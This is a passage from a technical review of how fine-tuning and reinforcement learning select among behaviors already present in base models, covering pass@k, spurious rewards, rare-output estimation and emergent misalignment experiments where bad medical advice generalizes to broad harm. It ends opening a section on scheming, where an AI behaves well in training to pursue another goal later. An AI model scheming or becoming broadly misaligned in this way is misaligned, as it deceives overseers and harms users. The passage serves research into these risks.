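Pass@k can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose a base model answers each of two problems correctly 1% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If the trained model solves one problem 60% of the time and never solves the other, pass@1 rises to 30% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama models did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k increased. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run,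 pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

Lucky guesses could explain the base models' success at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the correct answers. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K questions that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The researchers also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers about as much probability as its own more typical answers. That comparison used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

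A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that an ability has disappeared. If a model still shows the ability in one answer out of 10,000, a set of 256 samples would include it only 2.5% of the time. For predicting what training amplifies, the more useful result is that the base models could already solve nearly all the problems the trained models solved.

Supervised training on another model's solutions gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, scored higher than its base model at every k. The training text supplied ways of reasoning that the base model rarely or never produced.

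### Rewards that favor nothing

Random rewards directly test the claim that behaviors with equal reward keep their ratio. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. In one experiment, each answer received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when training rewarded correct answers.

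The model often writes Python code to work through a problem, although it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% after training with random rewards. The reweighting formula predicts that the share would stay at 65%.

Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time and answers without code 28.0%. If those accuracies had stayed fixed, the shift toward code would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Making the model begin by proposing to use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

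Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the rule stops rewarding further increases. A token at 90% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. Clipping can therefore favor common behaviors even when the rewards don't. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, code use did not reliably increase over 650 steps, and the results varied greatly between seeds.

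Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the outputs, meaning how spread out they are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the accuracy gains to contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination casts more doubt on the accuracy gains than on the increase in code use, because counting code use doesn't require knowing whether an answer is right.

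With informative rewards, a common behavior can also become less common. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, used code in 92.2% of its answers, but was right more often without code (61.5%) than with it (39.9%). Rewarding correct answers made it use less code. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same reward first increased the use of code and then reduced it, as the model got better at reasoning in words. A base-model count can therefore predict the early part of a training run but mispredict the end.

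### Which format takes over

The pretraining data of the Qwen models is not public, so it is hard to trace where their behaviors come from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K questions with RL, rewarding correct answers, and counted how often the models' answers used each format.

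In nearly every case, one format became dominant within the first pass through the questions, usually the one in which the base model had been most accurate.

| Model | Before RL | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million weights, with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
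| 1 billion weights, all three formats | Ordinary language least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Ordinary language |

The first two models had similar format frequencies as base models but ended up with opposite formats. The second came to use OpenMathInstruct1 almost exclusively, and its overall accuracy fell. If training had only removed wrong answers, OpenMathInstruct1 would have made up at most about 69% of that model's answers in these two formats, because its TinyGSM answers were right more often.

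These takeovers look more like the case in which training changes only how often the model uses each format. If TinyGSM answers start at 28% against 62% and are right 5 percentage points more often, the formula gives TinyGSM odds of 0.74 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 67 to 1 at β = 0.01, so a small lead in accuracy is enough for a takeover when the penalty is weak. Consistent with this, a stronger penalty preserved some answers in a minority format in one of the mixtures. But the formula still favors the more accurate format, so it doesn't explain the second and third models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model preferred ordinary language because it had more capacity to answer correctly that way. If so, how much a format can improve during training matters as well as how good it is at the start.

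### Reaching behavior the base model doesn't sample

The evidence for amplification comes from particular training runs, and longer or more varied training might do more than amplify existing behaviors. RL can't reward an output that never appears. One of the training sets that Yue and colleagues used had 2,000 problems, with eight answers sampled for each, so one pass produced 16,000 answers. A behavior that appears once in a million outputs would have a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in that pass.

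Training can still reach a behavior in stages even if it is too rare to appear in any realistic number of base-model samples. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each with a probability of one in 10,000, so the base model takes both in only one answer in 100 million. If the first step alone earns some reward, RL can make it common, and the complete solution then appears in about one answer in 10,000. Continued training can then amplify the complete solution too. At each stage, RL amplifies only what the current model already samples.

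Some researchers report such results. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, periodically resetting the reference model for the KL penalty. They report that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise claims that training on a planned sequence of tasks can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

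These claims are compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, who tested existing training methods and left open whether much more RL would eventually surpass the base model. Increasing the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved the trained model's pass@k, but the base model still overtook it. The disagreement is now mainly about how much training it takes to surpass the base model, and on which tasks. A zero count in the base model is therefore better evidence about a behavior's frequency after a short run than after a long one with intermediate rewards.

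### Putting the fine-tuning examples in the prompt

Plain sampling measures the base model before it has seen any fine-tuning data. To estimate a conditional frequency, an experimenter can put the fine-tuning examples D in the prompt, add a new input x, and sample the answer:

$$F_{\text{context}}(b) = P_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid D,\,x)}\big[\,y \text{ shows } b\,\big].$$

If the base model's predictions mix several possible rules, in-context learning shifts the mixture toward the rules that fit the examples better, much as data shift a Bayesian learner's beliefs. When the training set is ambiguous, so that the rules fit it about equally well, they should roughly keep their prior odds. The fits have to be very close, because if one rule makes each example just 1% more probable than another does, 1,000 examples change the odds between them by a factor of about 21,000.

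The method is useful only if fine-tuning on D generalizes similarly. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two on the same OPT models, which have 125 million to 30 billion weights. They gave each model 16 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They tested it on the part of HANS where two sentences share words but may differ in meaning. The table shows how many points better fine-tuning did than prompting on HANS, averaged over ten sets of examples from each of two datasets.

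| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and in-context learning generalize similarly, with large variation in both. At 30 billion weights, the averages nearly match. However, two methods can have equal averages and still lead to different rules for a particular set of examples. With MNLI examples in the prompt, the largest model generalized well for only four of the ten sets, so an experimenter who tried one set could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

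An example in the prompt can also improve a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the example's content. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a single worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, and RL on the same example raised it more. But Shao and colleagues report in a post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the same model's accuracy by 19.4 points over its default prompt. A prompt containing the fine-tuning examples therefore needs a control, such as a prompt with unrelated examples of the same length and format. Only the difference in counts between these two prompts can be due to the fine-tuning examples' content.

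The internal evidence also suggests that in-context learning is an imperfect substitute for fine-tuning. Its average shift is nearly at a right angle to LoRA's, and Gröger and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning, like LoRA, moves nearly all inputs in the same direction, while the effect of in-context learning depends more on the input. The total changes do become more alike in later layers, so the two methods may still produce similar answers through different internal processes. An experimenter would have to check this for the behavior in question by comparing the in-context count with the results of a few fine-tuning runs.

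### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Very low base-model frequencies can matter because the reward term is exponential. With a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, a behavior that occurs in one base-model output in a million rises to about 2% under the formula, but one that occurs in one in a billion rises to only 0.002%. Plain sampling would need millions of outputs to measure the one-in-a-million frequency and billions to measure the one-in-a-billion frequency.

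One can compute the probability of a single exact output without sampling, by feeding the output to the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of one half each give about one in a million. But a behavior such as refusing a request includes far too many possible wordings to list.

Importance sampling, which Scherlis and Belrose use for local volume, can handle this by drawing outputs from a second distribution q in which the behavior is common:

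$$F_{\text{base}}(b) = \mathrm{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[b(y)\,\frac{p_0(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

The second distribution, q, could be the base model with an added instruction to show the behavior. If half the outputs from q show it, and each of those is 500,000 times less likely under the original prompt than under q, the base-model frequency is one in a million.

The estimate becomes less reliable as outputs get longer, because the ratios p₀/q vary more. If their logarithms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then n samples from q are worth only about ne^(−s²) samples drawn directly from p₀. At s = 3, it takes about 8,000 samples from q to match one from p₀. A few outputs with very large ratios then determine the average, and a sample that misses them gives an estimate that is too low. The estimate also misses any form of the behavior that q never produces.

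Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small language model's most likely next token is a particular rare one when inputs are drawn at random. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the token, with fitting a distribution to the model's logits and extrapolating into its tail. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Because the randomness comes from the inputs, the result is a frequency over prompts rather than over answers to one prompt.

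Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also study variation between prompts, but to predict the worst cases. They estimate the probability that the model shows the behavior on each prompt, then track how the highest of these probabilities rises as they test more prompts. Suppose the highest is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. Continuing the trend gives one in 1,000 among 100,000 prompts. They report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. The forecast depends on the trend continuing, so it could fail if the behavior has a specific trigger that none of the tested prompts resembles.

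Both methods estimate what an existing model will do. Neither shows how fine-tuning will change the probabilities, so even a precise estimate of one in a billion requires the same uncertain extrapolation to the fine-tuned model as a rate of 1% counted from samples.

### How prompts and sampling settings change the count

Many benchmark tests don't sample from the base model's unmodified distribution. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability. Suppose a behavior depends on one token with a probability of 1%, and a single alternative has the other 99%. A temperature of 0.6 lowers the token's probability to about 0.05%, and top-p sampling removes it completely. Sampling to estimate a prior over behaviors should therefore use a temperature of 1 and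 keep every token, although the benchmark settings are reasonable for measuring how well a model solves problems.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much. An instruction to use Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points but lowered a small Llama model's by 28.6 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat a base model that has a few examples in its prompt, since such examples are very easy to add. A behavior's frequency can also depend on the prompt. If the behavior appears in 2% of outputs under one reasonable prompt and 40% under another, the base model has no single frequency for it, and the most relevant prompt is the one that fine-tuning will use.

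### From a share of outputs to a share of models

Even with the right prompts, a behavior that appears in 1% of base-model outputs won't necessarily appear in 1% of fine-tuned models. Suppose RL leaves every behavior's share unchanged, so each fine-tuned model shows this behavior in 1% of its outputs. Then the share of fine-tuned models that have the behavior is 0% if having it means showing it in most outputs, but nearly 100% if it means showing it at least once in 1,000 outputs.

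The two numbers do match in one simple case, where training repeatedly samples a batch of outputs from the model and refits the model to the proportions in that batch. If A has no advantage, its expected share stays at 1%, but chance moves its actual share up and down until it reaches 0% or 100%. A must take over in 1% of runs, because otherwise the average would have changed. Biologists use the same mathematical model for the spread of genes that have no effect on survival.

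Chance could be relevant to the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which one format always won. If it played a large part, a format with a 28% starting share would win only some runs, and two models with similar starting shares could easily end up with different formats. Repeating each run with many seeds would show whether the winner depends on the seed or on the pretrained model.

The pretrained model can matter even when its outputs look the same, as in Yang and Park's output-matching experiment. An experimenter may have to look at the activations instead. Researchers have used activations to predict emergent misalignment before fine-tuning, as the next section discusses.

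## Experiments that compare rival solutions to the same training data

One experimental design can test any of the measurements described so far. An experimenter builds an ambiguous training set, which two known rules fit equally well, and trains many networks on it with different seeds. She tests each network on inputs where the rules disagree and counts how many networks follow each rule. She also compares the rules on a measurement such as volume, LLC or base-model frequency, and checks whether it correctly predicts which rule more networks follow. To measure volume or LLC, she needs an example network for each rule, which she can get by training on data that only that rule fits.

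A single pair of rules is a weak test, because a measure with no predictive value would still favor the winner half the time. Such a measure would favor the winner in five out of five pairs only about 3% of the time. A measure taken on the networks after training may help explain why a rule won, but it can't predict the result.

### Two multiplication tables

Wu and Jaburi ran this experiment on small networks without pretraining. Their rival rules are two ways of combining 24 items. In one, which mathematicians call S4, the items are the 24 ways to rearrange four cards. Doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as one of the 24, so a table with 24 rows and 24 columns can list all 576 results.

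The second system, A4×Z/2Z, uses the same 24 items. Each rearrangement combines an even part, which is one of the 12 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, with a switch for whether to swap the first two cards as well. In S4, turning on the first item's switch changes how the second item's even part acts, whereas in A4×Z/2Z the even parts combine only with each other, and so do the switches. The two tables therefore agree whenever the first item's switch is off, and in a few other cases, for a total of 336 shared entries out of 576 (58%). Wu and Jaburi trained only on the shared entries, which a network can extend to either table.

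The experiment used 10,000 networks of about 4,000 weights each, which differed only in their initial weights. About 650 (6.5%) learned S4, about 50 (0.5%) learned A4×Z/2Z, and the other 93% learned neither. Sampling error can't explain the difference between the first two counts. Most networks memorized the training entries, so an experimenter who assumed that every run learned one of the two rules would misread the result.

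At the end of training, Wu and Jaburi recorded each network's training loss, LLC and weight norm (the overall size of its weights). Networks that learned S4 tended to have low values of all three. Those that learned A4×Z/2Z tended to have a higher loss and LLC, but still lower than was typical of networks that learned neither rule. One would expect this if training is biased toward simpler solutions. But the final loss correlated strongly with the LLC and moderately with the weight norm, so Wu and Jaburi could not tell which of the three mattered. They could not explain the correlation between loss and LLC, and suspect that it is peculiar to this kind of network and task.

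The correlation is a problem because a lower loss would favor S4 even if the two solutions had the same LLC. Many networks that learned neither table also had a low LLC and a low loss, so a low LLC did not show that a network had learned either one. Wu and Jaburi suggest that these networks may have found other simple rules.

A small difference in LLC would be enough to produce S4's lead. At equal loss, a Bayesian learner would favor S4 by 13 to 1 after 336 examples if the LLCs differed by 0.44.

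Other pairs of tables gave less clear results. For a larger pair based on rearranging five cards, 4 of 100 networks learned one table and 6 learned the other, which is too few to show a preference. In another pair, the order of the items matters in one table but not in the other, and networks learned only the table where it doesn't matter. Wu and Jaburi looked for a measure of a table's complexity that would always predict which table networks learn more often, but didn't find one.

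They also tested when it becomes fixed which rule a network learns. They added a little noise to the weights at various points in training, resumed training, and checked whether the network still learned the same rule. In the runs they describe, the rule became fixed some time after training began but well before it showed in the network's answers to new questions. The LLC dropped sharply only as those answers improved, so it did not provide the same early sign.

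A network can also lose a rule that fits its training data perfectly. Wu and Jaburi trained networks on unambiguous data until they had learned the five-card system, then continued training on the ambiguous entries. About 7% of the networks partly lost the rule while still getting every training entry right.

### A surface rule and a grammatical rule

An older experiment tested how pretraining affects which solution a model learns. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned RoBERTa models to sort sentences into two classes. In one of their tasks, every positive example has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has "the" before "a". A model can learn either pattern, and test sentences with only one of the two features show which it learned. The experiment used 20 such tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features.

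Warstadt and colleagues pretrained three models at each of four data sizes, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and also tested the public RoBERTa-base model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They scored each fine-tuned model from −1 (always follows the surface rule) to 1 (always follows the grammatical rule). When the training data were fully ambiguous, the models with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface rule. RoBERTa-base tended to follow the grammatical rule, but it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

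The result also depended on which two features the experiment compared. Most models preferred a grammatical rule to one based on sentence length, but they strongly preferred a rule based on capitalized words to a grammatical one.

To measure how strong each preference was, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule.

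| Words of pretraining | Examples needed for the grammatical rule to overtake the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Partway through the switch with none |

These counts can distinguish models that have the same run frequency. If two models learn the surface rule in every run, both have a run frequency of zero for the grammatical rule, but one may need far fewer examples to change. Suppose each added example multiplies the odds of the grammatical rule by the same factor. The number needed to reach even odds is then proportional to the logarithm of the prior odds against it. Under this assumption, those log odds were between 1 and 10 times as large at 100 million words as at 1 billion. Examples may not have such equal effects under gradient descent,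 so the counts are better for ranking models than for calculating odds.

Warstadt and colleagues also checked whether each model could learn each feature from unambiguous data. Most could, including many that later relied on the surface rule. The ability to learn a feature therefore did not predict whether a model would use it when another feature worked equally well.

How *easily* one can read a feature from a network's activations may be a better predictor. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when several features predict the label equally well, networks tend to favor the one that is easiest to decode before training. For pretrained models, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a similar finding by Lovering and colleagues that one can predict a feature's influence from how extractable it is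 after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. The 2023 paper found the same kind of bias in reinforcement learning. The results for RoBERTa are compatible with this, because scores near the ceiling on unambiguous data show that a model can learn both features, but not how easily it learns each one.

The RoBERTa experiment had 3,471 fine-tuning runs, but only three for each combination of pretrained model, task and number of added examples. Those three used different learning rates, so the experiment can't show how often any one model and recipe leads to a given solution. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* suggests that three runs may be too few. When the training data fit either a counting rule or a hierarchical rule, LSTMs (an older type of network) consistently learned the hierarchical rule, but transformers learned different rules depending on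 the seed and training settings.

### A narrow and a general way to give bad advice

A large pretrained model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice can fit the data either by giving harmful advice only on medical questions or by becoming harmful in general. The general result, called emergent misalignment, is common, though people who see the data would probably expect the narrow one.

In the research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. The starting weights θ0 here come from chat training as well as pretraining.

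The first attempt to train a model that was misaligned only in its medical advice involved adding good advice on other subjects to the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. The broad misalignment disappeared once that share fell to a twelfth, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss:

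$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + c\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{other}}(\theta,\theta_0).$$

The second term is the KL divergence between the chat model's outputs and the fine-tuned model's on questions about other subjects, and c sets its strength. A model trained with this penalty gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general evaluation questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, and it gives bad medical advice about as often as the general solution that ordinary training produces instead.

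When the penalty was weak, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show, so a yes-or-no test would have counted them as narrow. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not become broadly misaligned when their weights were scaled up, and the comparisons below use these models.

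Soligo and colleagues trained a general and a narrow version of each of three adapters: a LoRA of rank 32, a LoRA of rank 1, and a steering vector, which adds the same numbers to the activations for every input. All three act on layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The steering vector is like the shift adapter of Gröger and colleagues, but in a single layer. Even the steering vector could make the model give bad advice on medical questions only, so the later layers must respond to the same shift differently depending on the question.

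### Efficiency, stability and what happens without the penalty

To measure efficiency, Soligo and colleagues multiplied each adapter's weights by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The general solution usually reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the other solution did. Its lowest loss was also below the other solution's.

For stability, they replaced each adapter weight matrix or vector x with

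$$x' = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon\,y,$$

where y is random noise at a right angle to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of the original weights remain. At any given ε, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution with all three adapters.

Finally, they removed the penalty from the narrow models and continued training. The models with steering vectors and those with LoRA adapters all returned to the general solution. Adding the penalty to a general model eventually made it narrow.

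These measures are closely related to a solution's probability under random changes to the starting weights θ0. The adapter's norm is roughly the solution's distance from θ0, and noise tolerance reflects how wide the region around the solution is. Both measures favor the general solution, as does the loss.

The noise test depends on the adapter's norm, though, because the noise is proportional to it. If a narrow adapter has 1.5 times the norm of a general one, the same ε moves its weights about 1.5 times as far, which could explain part of its apparent instability. Testing both adapters with noise of the same absolute size would help separate this effect from a real difference in stability.

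Ordinary training moves the model from the narrow solution back to the general one, so the narrow solution is probably not a minimum of the ordinary loss, and the usual LLC doesn't apply to it. The version of the LLC based on KL divergence would apply, but it wouldn't measure how well each solution fits the medical data.

They also found that the general solution changed the chat model's outputs about twice as much as the narrow one did, measured by KL divergence, on both medical and general questions. Yet the general solution is closer to the starting model in weight space. Shenfeld and colleagues showed that some reinforcement learning finds the solution that changes outputs least. Applied here, that rule would have wrongly predicted the narrow solution, but their proof does not cover supervised fine-tuning, which these experiments used.

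### Why the general solution might fit better

Surprisingly, a generally harmful model fits bad medical advice better than a model trained to be harmful only on medical questions. A commenter on the research update asked why, and one of its authors suggested that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognize a medical question. It would then give the harmful training answer a very low probability, making the loss for that example large. The general model would avoid this loss because it doesn't need to recognize medical questions to give harmful answers.

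Suppose the log-probability of a harmful answer is 20 nats lower when the model treats the question as non-medical. Doing so for 1% of the medical questions would then add 0.2 nats to the average loss per answer, even if the model did perfectly on the rest.

The commenter replied that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and that a model could treat doubtful cases as medical. This would not make it give harmful answers to questions that are clearly about something else. The commenter proposed instead that training reaches a good version of a simple policy sooner than a good version of a complicated one. The author had offered the misfire account only as a possibility, and the research update does not test it.

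A narrow model has much less extra loss if it is slightly unsure whether a question is medical than if it misses the question outright. If it treats a question as 99% likely to be medical and mixes its two kinds of answer in that proportion, the extra loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per answer. Over 6,000 answers, this adds up to about 60 nats. A Bayesian learner that gave the two solutions equal prior odds would then favor the general one by about 10²⁶ to 1, so a tiny imperfection in the condition could decide the outcome.

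If models learn the general solution because it fits the data better, then the data only appear ambiguous, and this result is only weak evidence of how common that solution was before training. The experiments with added good advice provide some evidence against this explanation. Good answers on other subjects should raise the loss of a generally harmful model, yet models became broadly misaligned even when five sixths of the data were good answers. But those examples may not have covered the general evaluation questions, so a model could behave well on the added subjects and still misbehave elsewhere.

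Another comment noted that GPT-4o wrote the harmful examples under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a similarly simple change of personality may reproduce the data well. Limiting that change to the subject of the examples would take additional learning. If so, harmful advice collected from many human authors might favor the general solution less.

The number of different examples also matters. Soligo and colleagues could train a narrow model without a penalty by repeating about 4 examples with a rank-1 LoRA, or 15 to 25 with a rank-32 LoRA. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. With rank 1, as few as 5 examples sometimes caused broad misalignment.

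Other properties of the data, such as response length, can also affect the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately, but that a difference in response lengths explained much of this. When the lengths were equalized, models could again switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the cause of the broad generalization is still contested, and that a measured rate can reflect a general loss of ability as well as misalignment. Comparing a narrow solution with a general one therefore requires control data matched in length and form, and a separate test of ability.

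### Looking for a narrow solution without a penalty

If the narrow solution were merely hard to reach, a different learning schedule might find it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five types of schedule, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. The paper then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

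With 24 everyday questions, the largest such advantage in harmlessness was 19 points out of 100. It fell to 4 points with 200 questions and to 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics. The large gaps were therefore mostly noise from using too few questions. Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment scores, and the correlation between loss and alignment reached 0.84 on the larger question sets.

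This agrees with the results of Soligo and colleagues, but the search was limited. Runs with different schedules often ended with similar training losses, so they may all have reached the same region of weights.

### What the model already contains

The same study tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict how harmless its answers will be afterward. The researchers recorded activations while the model read each question, measured their squared size along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear formula to predict the harmlessness scores after fine-tuning from these measurements. On questions left out of the fit, the formula explained 22% to 52% of the variance. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average. Activations from the base model predicted the scores about as well as those from the chat model.

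The base model's own answers were a weaker predictor. Its harmlessness scores correlated with those of the fine-tuned models at about 0.3 on average, which corresponds to 9% of the variance. The comparison is rough because the two results cover different sets of models, but it fits Yang and Park's finding that activations can matter when outputs look the same.

Predicting scores from activations does not yet let us estimate a behavior's frequency in advance. The formula needs the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions to predict its scores on the rest. It also predicts which questions a misaligned model answers badly, rather than whether training produces a general or a narrow solution. And because activations reflect a question's topic and wording, a formula based on the text alone might predict the scores equally well. Tests with shuffled scores don't rule this out, since they only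 check whether the predictions could be due to chance.

The researchers also measured, before fine-tuning, how much the activations for each test question overlapped with those for the training prompts. Questions with more overlap later shifted in directions more like those of the training prompts. In the middle of the network, the overlap explained 84% of the variance in this similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. Near the output, it explained only 26%.

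### Changing the pretraining mix

Correlations like these can't show whether pretraining causes the difference. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, changed the pretraining data in a synthetic setting. Each prompt in their data is a sequence of hidden steps, and each task has two acceptable answers. In one task, the acceptable answers are the last step and the first. Neither answer is better, so the researchers chose one to represent aligned behavior and the other to represent misaligned behavior.

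The researchers pretrained a small GPT-2 model on both aligned and misaligned answers, trained it to always give the aligned answer, and then briefly fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain (the counterpart of a subject such as medicine). They then measured how often the model gave misaligned answers in other domains and subtracted the rate from before this fine-tuning.

| Misaligned share of pretraining | Spread to other domains, easiest task | Spread to other domains, hardest task | Hardest task, relative to the trained domain |
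|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 15–18% | About 7% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 15–18% | About 15% | 0.37 |

For the hardest task, these ratios imply that misaligned answers in the trained domain rose only from about 35% to 41%, so most of the extra spread came from broader generalization rather than more effective fine-tuning in that domain. For the easiest task, tripling the misaligned share of pretraining made almost no difference. A behavior's frequency in pretraining can influence fine-tuning even after the developer has trained the model to do something else, but how much depends on the task.

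Misalignment also spread more between domains when the aligned model had been more accurate on the task before the harmful fine-tuning, although Askin and colleagues tested this on only six tasks.

Their experiments with ordinary language suggest that "narrow" and "general" are too coarse. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights on bad advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries about medicine, finance or sports. Misalignment spread more evenly between subjects than between types of request. A model fine-tuned on harmful medical tutoring could therefore give harmful answers across many subjects, but only to a fairly narrow range of request types. Counting runs would require treating spread across subjects and spread across request types as separate behaviors.

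### Which measures favored the winner

| Measure | Before fine-tuning? | What the experiment found | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC, Wu and Jaburi | No | Lower for the more common rule | Strong correlation with loss |
| Ability to learn each feature, Warstadt and colleagues | Yes | Did not predict the preferred rule | Most scores near the ceiling |
| Amount of pretraining, Warstadt and colleagues | Yes | More pretraining favored grammar | Models with the least text were also smaller |
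| Norm and noise tolerance, Soligo and colleagues | No | Both favored the general solution | Noise scales with norm, and losses differ |
| Change in outputs, Soligo and colleagues | No | Favored the narrow solution, which lost | Theory covers a different training method |
| Activations, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* | Yes | Partly predicted scores for each question | Does not compare rival solutions |
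| Pretraining mix, Askin and colleagues | Yes | Affected spread on the hardest task | Small synthetic model |

The measures that most clearly favored the winning solution were taken on networks that had already finished training, and in both cases that solution also had a lower loss. The experiments therefore can't show whether volume or simplicity would predict which solution training reaches when the solutions fit equally well. The measures available before fine-tuning are less affected by this problem, but they predict preferences and degrees of spread rather than the share of runs that end in each solution.

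None of these experiments compared the LLC, local volume or solution density of two rival solutions in a large pretrained model. The steering vectors of Soligo and colleagues would be a practical place to start because they have few trainable parameters. If a vector has 5,000 entries, a 1% error in the radius of its region changes the log-volume by only about 50 nats, so the estimate could detect a difference between the two solutions that is much larger than this.

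Such a test would also need some runs to end in the narrow solution. If every run ended in the general one, many different measures could fit the result. An experimenter could produce a mix with the method that Warstadt and colleagues used, adding harmless answers on other subjects a few at a time and fine-tuning with many seeds at each step until about half the runs became narrow. Repeating this with other harmful subjects and other starting models would show whether the solutions with the largest estimated volume also took the most harmless answers to displace.

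## What measured frequencies could show about which goals training selects

Much of the interest in these frequencies comes from a dispute about scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training because this helps it pursue a different goal later. A schemer and a well-meaning system can give the same answers throughout training, so the training data fit both. Some researchers argue that training will usually produce a schemer, because far more goals lead to good behavior through scheming than directly. Others reply that the number of possible goals doesn't tell us which goals training will produce. Both sides argue mostly from theory and results on ordinary generalization.

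### How the counting argument works

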